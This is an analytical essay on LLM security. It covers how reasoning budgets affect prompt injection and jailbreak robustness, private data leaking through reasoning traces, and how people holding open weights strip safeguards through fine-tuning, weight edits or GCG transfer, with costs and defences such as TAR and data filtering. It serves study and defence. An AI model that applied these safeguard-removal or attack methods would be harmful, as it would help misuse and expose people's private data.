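These attacks increase the compute needed to use reasoning as a defence, though they don't make a model break its rules. QwQ-32B resisted prompt injection best with a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens. If its ordinary queries need 500, an attacker could make a query use up to 32 times as many. If 1% of queries used the full budget, average reasoning would rise by 31%, and if 10% did, it would roughly quadruple.

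### Reading the reasoning

Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually hide the model's full reasoning, but open models and some commercial services show it. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated their three tests and judged only the reasoning. They counted a case as a failure if the reasoning contained harmful material, such as a secret or an unsafe instruction.

By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. In the prompt injection test, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness fell from about 90% with 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% with 16,000. It fell by roughly 60% in the test with secrets. For harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

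Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple argument. If the first 100 tokens of a text contain something harmful, so do the first 200. The chance of at least one harmful token therefore can't fall as the text gets longer. Now suppose that each token has at least a chance $p$ of being harmful, whatever came before it. The chance that all $L$ tokens are harmless is then at most $(1-p)^L$, so

$$\Pr(\text{at least one harmful token}) \geq 1-(1-p)^L.$$

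With a $p$ of 0.01%, this lower bound is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. It approaches 100% as the reasoning grows.

The first part of the argument holds when the longer text begins the same way as the shorter one. A fixed cap meets this condition because it only determines where the reasoning stops. But a model at high effort may reason differently from the first token, and might conclude sooner that it should not repeat a secret. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) found in *Safer Reasoning Traces* that a larger reasoning budget increased leaks of personal data in some models and reduced them in others.

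The bound also holds only if the risk per token never falls below $p$. That may not be true once a model has decided to refuse and is wording its reply. The results for R1-Qwen-14B suggest that the risk isn't constant. If it were, a 10% failure rate after 100 tokens would rise to 80% after about 1,500 and to nearly 100% well before 16,000. Either the risk falls during the reasoning, or some prompts are much riskier than others.

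### When does harmful reasoning do harm?

In an ordinary prompt injection, the attacker wants to change the final answer or the agent's actions. Harmful text in the reasoning does no damage if the model then ignores the injection. The model may have quoted the attacker's instruction only to reject it. Wu and colleagues make the same point, so the drop from 90% to below 20% does not mean that more hijackings succeeded. On the same kind of test, longer reasoning made the final answers of most models more robust.

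A model that can use tools while it reasons can do harm before it gives a final answer, for example by sending data or money. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting open models write tool calls in their reasoning. The share of cases in which Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls fell from 100% with 100 tokens of reasoning to about 87% with 8,000. Part of the drop may be because 100 tokens leave little room to call any tool. The tools were also imaginary, so the test is weak evidence about models trained to use real ones.

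Secrets in a model's reasoning can do harm if an attacker can read it, even when the answer leaves them out. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave open models invented personal records and told them to disclose each person's data only to that person. With thinking on, 3% to 49% of complete replies leaked protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. For Qwen3 8B, thinking reduced the share of answers that leaked data from 55% to 42%. But 65% of its replies with thinking leaked data in either the answer or the reasoning, so thinking made the model safer only if nobody could read its reasoning. Gemma 4 31B leaked data in only 3% of replies.

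Reasoning about harmful requests can do similar damage. A model might work out dangerous instructions in its reasoning and then refuse to give them in its answer, but the refusal doesn't prevent harm if the user can read the reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't always keep it secret. Wu and colleagues cite a Gray Swan competition in which people extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some systems also keep earlier reasoning in the conversation, where the model can repeat it later. When Otroshi Shahreza asked Olmo 3 7B Think a follow-up question after such a leak, it revealed part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations.

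Even a model's refusal can reveal private information. Otroshi Shahreza asked Qwen3 32B whether other people had a mental-health diagnosis. With thinking on, the model refused to answer for 75% of people who had one. It refused for 25% of those who didn't, and usually answered "no" for the rest. The model had checked the record before deciding whether to refuse, so a refusal suggested that the person had a diagnosis. Hiding the reasoning or removing names and numbers from the answer wouldn't prevent this.

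### What it costs to restore the benefit

A minimum reasoning budget counters attempts to make the model think less, including through a low effort setting. It also limits the damage from routing errors, but customers lose some of the savings from low effort. It does little against puzzles that divert the model's reasoning, because it can't ensure that the model uses the tokens to apply its rules.

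A cap on reasoning tokens limits how much compute an attacker can force a model to use per query. For a model with 32 billion parameters, lowering the cap from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 reduces that maximum from about 2,000 TFLOP to about 260. But the cap can also cut short the model's reasoning on honest users' hard problems. *OTora* (2026), a study of such attacks on agents, notes that an attacker can adapt to limits on each step by making the agent take more steps. An agent therefore also needs a limit on the whole task.

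Detecting the attacks has proved harder. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial and open guardrails, and none flagged their attacks. Detectors that checked both prompts and replies missed 98.4% of Liu and colleagues' attacks. In Kumar and colleagues' test, rewording outside material before the model read it kept reasoning to at most 1.5 times the normal amount, but accuracy fell from 60% without an attack to between 40% and 50%. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found no defence that researchers had tested against an attacker who adapts to it.

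Kumar and colleagues also suggest setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, so that a web page can't increase it. This needs almost no compute, but it prevents the model from reasoning longer when it finds something suspicious on the page. A second model could instead read the reasoning as it appears and stop it when it drifts from the task. By the formula $2NT$, a monitor with 3 billion parameters would add about 9% to the compute that a 32-billion-parameter model uses for reasoning. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) proposes using the model's own attention patterns to recognise loops and excessive reflection, while leaving useful reflection alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest watching the refusal signal throughout the reasoning. These methods address distraction more directly than a cap does, but an attacker might learn to evade them.

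Hiding the reasoning takes no extra compute and keeps most people from reading it, but honest users can no longer check it. A developer who shows or stores the reasoning needs to scan it as well as the answer. Of the 629 leaks that *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) examined, 20.8% appeared only in the reasoning, where a filter on the answer would miss them. Ahrend and colleagues compared four kinds of filter, from simple rules to a second language model, and none worked best for every model and budget. Telling the model not to repeat personal data in its reasoning takes almost no extra compute, but it did not significantly reduce leaks in any model Otroshi Shahreza tested.

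Tool calls need the same permission checks during reasoning as after it, which may add a short delay to each call. For personal records, ordinary access control is more reliable than any amount of reasoning. The software can check who is logged in and give the model only the data that person may see, so the model has nothing else to leak. Access control doesn't help when the task requires a secret, such as a password that an agent must use but not reveal.

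## Which protections remain when the attacker has the model's weights?

Reasoning budgets, filters and access controls protect a model only while someone other than the attacker runs it. An attacker who has the weights can run a private copy without these protections, or retrain the copy until it stops refusing. Retraining takes little compute even for large models, and most defences against it fail once the attacker tunes the retraining method. The weights are less useful for attacking a copy that someone else runs, because that copy keeps its safety training and its operator decides how long it reasons.

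Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, but an attacker would have to steal the weights of a closed model.

### Attacking someone else's copy

An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients and search for an attack in private. The operator of a hosted copy of the model then sees only the finished attack. This defeats safeguards that look for repeated failed attempts, but the operator's filters and reasoning budget still apply.

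Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning helps against an even stronger attacker, who can feed the model soft tokens. A soft token can be any list of numbers instead of the fixed embedding of an ordinary token, so gradient descent can adjust it directly. They optimised soft tokens on one set of arithmetic problems and tested them on another, at several reasoning lengths.

Attacks with unrestricted soft tokens soon succeeded almost every time. The tokens also grew to more than 1,000 times the size of an ordinary embedding, so a second version of the attack limited them to the average size. Longer reasoning made this version less effective on nearly all tasks, but it still succeeded with enough tokens at the reasoning lengths tested. The model was least robust when the user's problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. The size limit also made the tokens harder to optimise,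 so a better search might succeed more often.

Zaremba and colleagues call the embedding attack unrealistic because standard APIs accept text, not embeddings. Their results are best read as a rough upper limit on what a gradient-based attack could achieve against a hosted model. White-box image attacks are a more practical threat because an attacker can upload an altered image.

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can use another model's instead. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B and gave the resulting strings to Qwen3-8B. The attack success rate (ASR) levelled off at 15% within ten steps. They conclude that more compute would not have helped, but a search longer than ten steps might find strings that transfer better.

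Searching on the small model appeals to an attacker because it takes less compute. On a 100-token prompt, each search step takes about 13 TFLOP on the small model and would take 210 on the large one. Per TFLOP, the transferred attack increased risk more than five times as much as running GCG directly on Qwen3-4B, although the direct attack reached a higher ASR of 36%. The source model is unclear, however, because the paper's description of its setup lists an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. If that is correct, the search saved almost no compute.

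### Running the model without its safeguards

Someone who runs the model personally sets its reasoning budget and doesn't need to trick it into thinking less. If $\text{ASR}(R)$ is the success rate with $R$ reasoning tokens, this attacker can choose the setting that gives

$$\max_R \text{ASR}(R).$$

The model is therefore only as robust as it is at its worst setting. Judging by the jailbreaks tested by Hoang et al. and Jiang et al., the worst setting is very short reasoning for GPT-OSS-20B but normal reasoning for the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model. Tests should cover both settings. However, *Fool's Gold* (2026) notes that tampering studies rarely state whether thinking was on, even though it measurably changes the results and the attacker can force either mode.

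The attacker can also leave out the operator's security specification and filters, and commercial hosts may leave out some of these too. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), which appeared two weeks after Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, compared two services for the model. Moonshot's own service used reasoning and a filter, while another company ran the official weights with reasoning off and no filter.

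A model's size can make it harder to run a private copy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at four bits per parameter its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. But *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out that size stops being an obstacle once anyone with enough hardware offers the model as a service.

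Like reasoning length, the number of layers a model uses at inference affects its robustness. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) studied early-exit models, which can produce each token without using all their layers. They left the original model unchanged and added small modules that predict the next token after 15, 18 or 21 of its 32 layers. They ran 150 steps of GCG against each exit, on 50 harmful requests from each of two standard sets. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, with its scores on a general knowledge test (MMLU) and a test of everyday reasoning (HellaSwag). Guessing would score 25% on either test.

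| Layers used | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, AdvBench | General knowledge | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4% | 2% | 31% | 52% |
| 18 | 12% | 0% | 61% | 58% |
| 21 | 12% | 12% | 63% | 64% |
| 32 (all) | 28% | 28% | 62% | 79% |

Here, attacks failed more often when the model used less compute per token. With 15 layers, the model was barely better than guessing at general knowledge, so it may have been too weak to write a harmful answer. That explanation is less convincing at 18 layers, because the model's knowledge had recovered but attacks still succeeded much less often than on the full model. On Llama 2 7B, exiting early made little difference. Using 15 layers instead of all of them lowered the attack success rate from 44% to 36% on HarmBench and from 54% to 46% on AdvBench.

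A hosting company could use an early exit to save compute and perhaps gain some robustness, though output quality would fall. An attacker with the weights would run all 32 layers instead.

### Retraining the model

Refusals depend on training, so more training can remove them. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported doing this on a single chip in one minute for Llama 3 8B and 30 minutes for Llama 3 70B. In 2022, the same job had taken hundreds of chip-hours. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, could do at most $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs in half an hour. Pre-training the 70B model on 15 trillion tokens took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, or 3.5 million times as much.

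*Guardrails Under Test* puts the cost of cutting a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1% at less than $200, or less than 2 cents per request over 10,000 harmful requests. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, finding a universal jailbreak for some hosted models would cost at least $14,200. The two figures cover different models and kinds of harm, but the gap suggests why an attacker would prefer to retrain an open model if it is capable enough.

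Fine-tuning has also removed refusals from reasoning models. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, reported that fine-tuning stripped DeepSeek-R1's safeguards while preserving the quality of its answers. In *The dark deep side of DeepSeek* (2025), a smaller model from the same family answered 96% of harmful requests after fine-tuning. Its reasoning rarely mentioned safety, and when it did, later steps overrode the concern. The model also used its reasoning to answer requests that a fine-tuned Mistral-7B still refused. When fine-tuning has removed the safety rules a model would apply in its reasoning, longer reasoning can improve its harmful answers.

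In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found much the same when they rewarded the company's open reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but that budget also covered training to improve the model's skills in biology and hacking. Removing refusals alone would probably cost far less.

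The broadest test found no open model that could withstand tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of attack on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, searching 40 configurations for each pairing of attack and model. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (specific, convincing help), and excluded attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. For every model, the worst remaining attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74.

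Larger models were no safer than smaller ones after fine-tuning. With one method, harmfulness reached 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for Llama 3 8B. The test included only two large models, but both results are evidence against size protecting a model from retraining. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models somewhat more harmful, so businesses can weaken safeguards by accident.

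### What does tamper resistance cost?

Some researchers extend adversarial training from attacks on the input to attacks on the weights. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe a method called TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning during training. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda L_{\text{useful}}(\theta).$$

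Here $a$ is a simulated attack from a set $\mathcal{A}$, and $a(\theta)$ is the model's parameters after that attack. $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low if the attacked model still refuses, $L_{\text{useful}}$ is low if the original model still does ordinary work well, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. As in ordinary adversarial training, the developer must choose the attacks in advance.

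TAR offered some protection in Hossain and colleagues' tests, lowering the worst harmfulness score for Llama 3 8B from 0.88 to 0.76. But it also reduced the model's general knowledge score from 45% to 18% before any attack. Latent adversarial training showed no clear benefit against tampering.

Other defences worked only against weak attacks. A tuned version of one, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker was limited to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. Without those limits, the attack scored at least 0.82 against every version of the two defences that Hossain and colleagues tuned. Such defences make attacks harder, but not by enough to matter to someone who can run ordinary fine-tuning.

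Some attackers don't need to retrain the model. Kuo and colleagues edited the weights of Llama 3.1 8B directly to suppress refusals, and counted a request as broken if any of 96 edited versions answered it. On one set of requests, the attack success rate rose from 5% to 26% with TAR and from 2% to 73% with SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Without either defence, it reached 85%. TAR's advantage is uncertain, though, because the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test on another set.

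Removing dangerous knowledge has worked better than training the model to withhold it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did as well as before on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the missing material, whereas other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. By the formula $6ND$, the attack used

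$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

At the same number of tokens per step, 300 steps would take about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, so filtering raised the compute required for the attack at least 30-fold. The filter took 0.83% of the compute for training the model, or about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. That is about 15 times as much compute as the attack, but the developer runs the filter only once.

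The barrier looks lower when measured in dollars. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. An attacker could train for far longer than the researchers did, and the experiments don't show when the protection would fail.

Filtering also has a narrower purpose than refusal training. It can keep a model from learning specialised facts, but not from using them when an attacker supplies them in a document. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this unless the attackers also fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents. Light filtering may also achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for GPT-OSS, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were about as high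 as those of o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

### What open release changes

The three methods leave different amounts of protection, depending on what the attacker does with the weights.

| Method | Attacks on someone else's copy | Running a private copy | Retraining a private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Direct searches take more compute | Needs more hardware | Takes more compute, but works as well |
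| Adversarial training | Protection stays in place | Protection stays in place, but the attacker has unlimited attempts | Fine-tuning can remove it |
| Longer reasoning | Protects if the operator uses it | Attacker can switch it off | Can help the attacker |

The first column matters most for prompt injection, because an attacker who retrains a private copy doesn't change the victim's agent. Adversarial training and longer reasoning can therefore still protect honest users of an open model if they keep these protections in place. The other two columns matter most for misuse, where the attacker wants harmful answers and can get them from any copy.

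Once a model's safeguards are gone, the main limit on misuse is what the model can do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* defines a model's "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capabilities between its versions with and without safeguards. If a larger model has more dangerous abilities, releasing its weights can increase the possible harm even if the original version refuses more reliably.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts this reasoning and calls for tests of the modified versions that an attacker could feasibly make. Before the release, OpenAI compared its retrained version of the model with other models. The retrained version did worse than the closed model o3 on most biology tests and was at most slightly ahead of other open models, which OpenAI had not retrained. These results contributed to the decision to release the original model. The comparison measures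 how much harm a release adds to what is already possible, so each capable open model makes the next release easier to justify.

Some models have few refusals for an attacker to remove. The UK and US government AI testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Moonshot, the developer, could have added filters or blocked users while it alone ran the model, but it can't recall the weights now that others have copies.

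*Guardrails Under Test* proposes testing, before a model is released, how well its safeguards resist removal, and placing legal duties on companies that host open models. Those duties could restore some filtering and monitoring for models as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves, but would do little about an 8-billion-parameter model, which fits on a single home graphics card.
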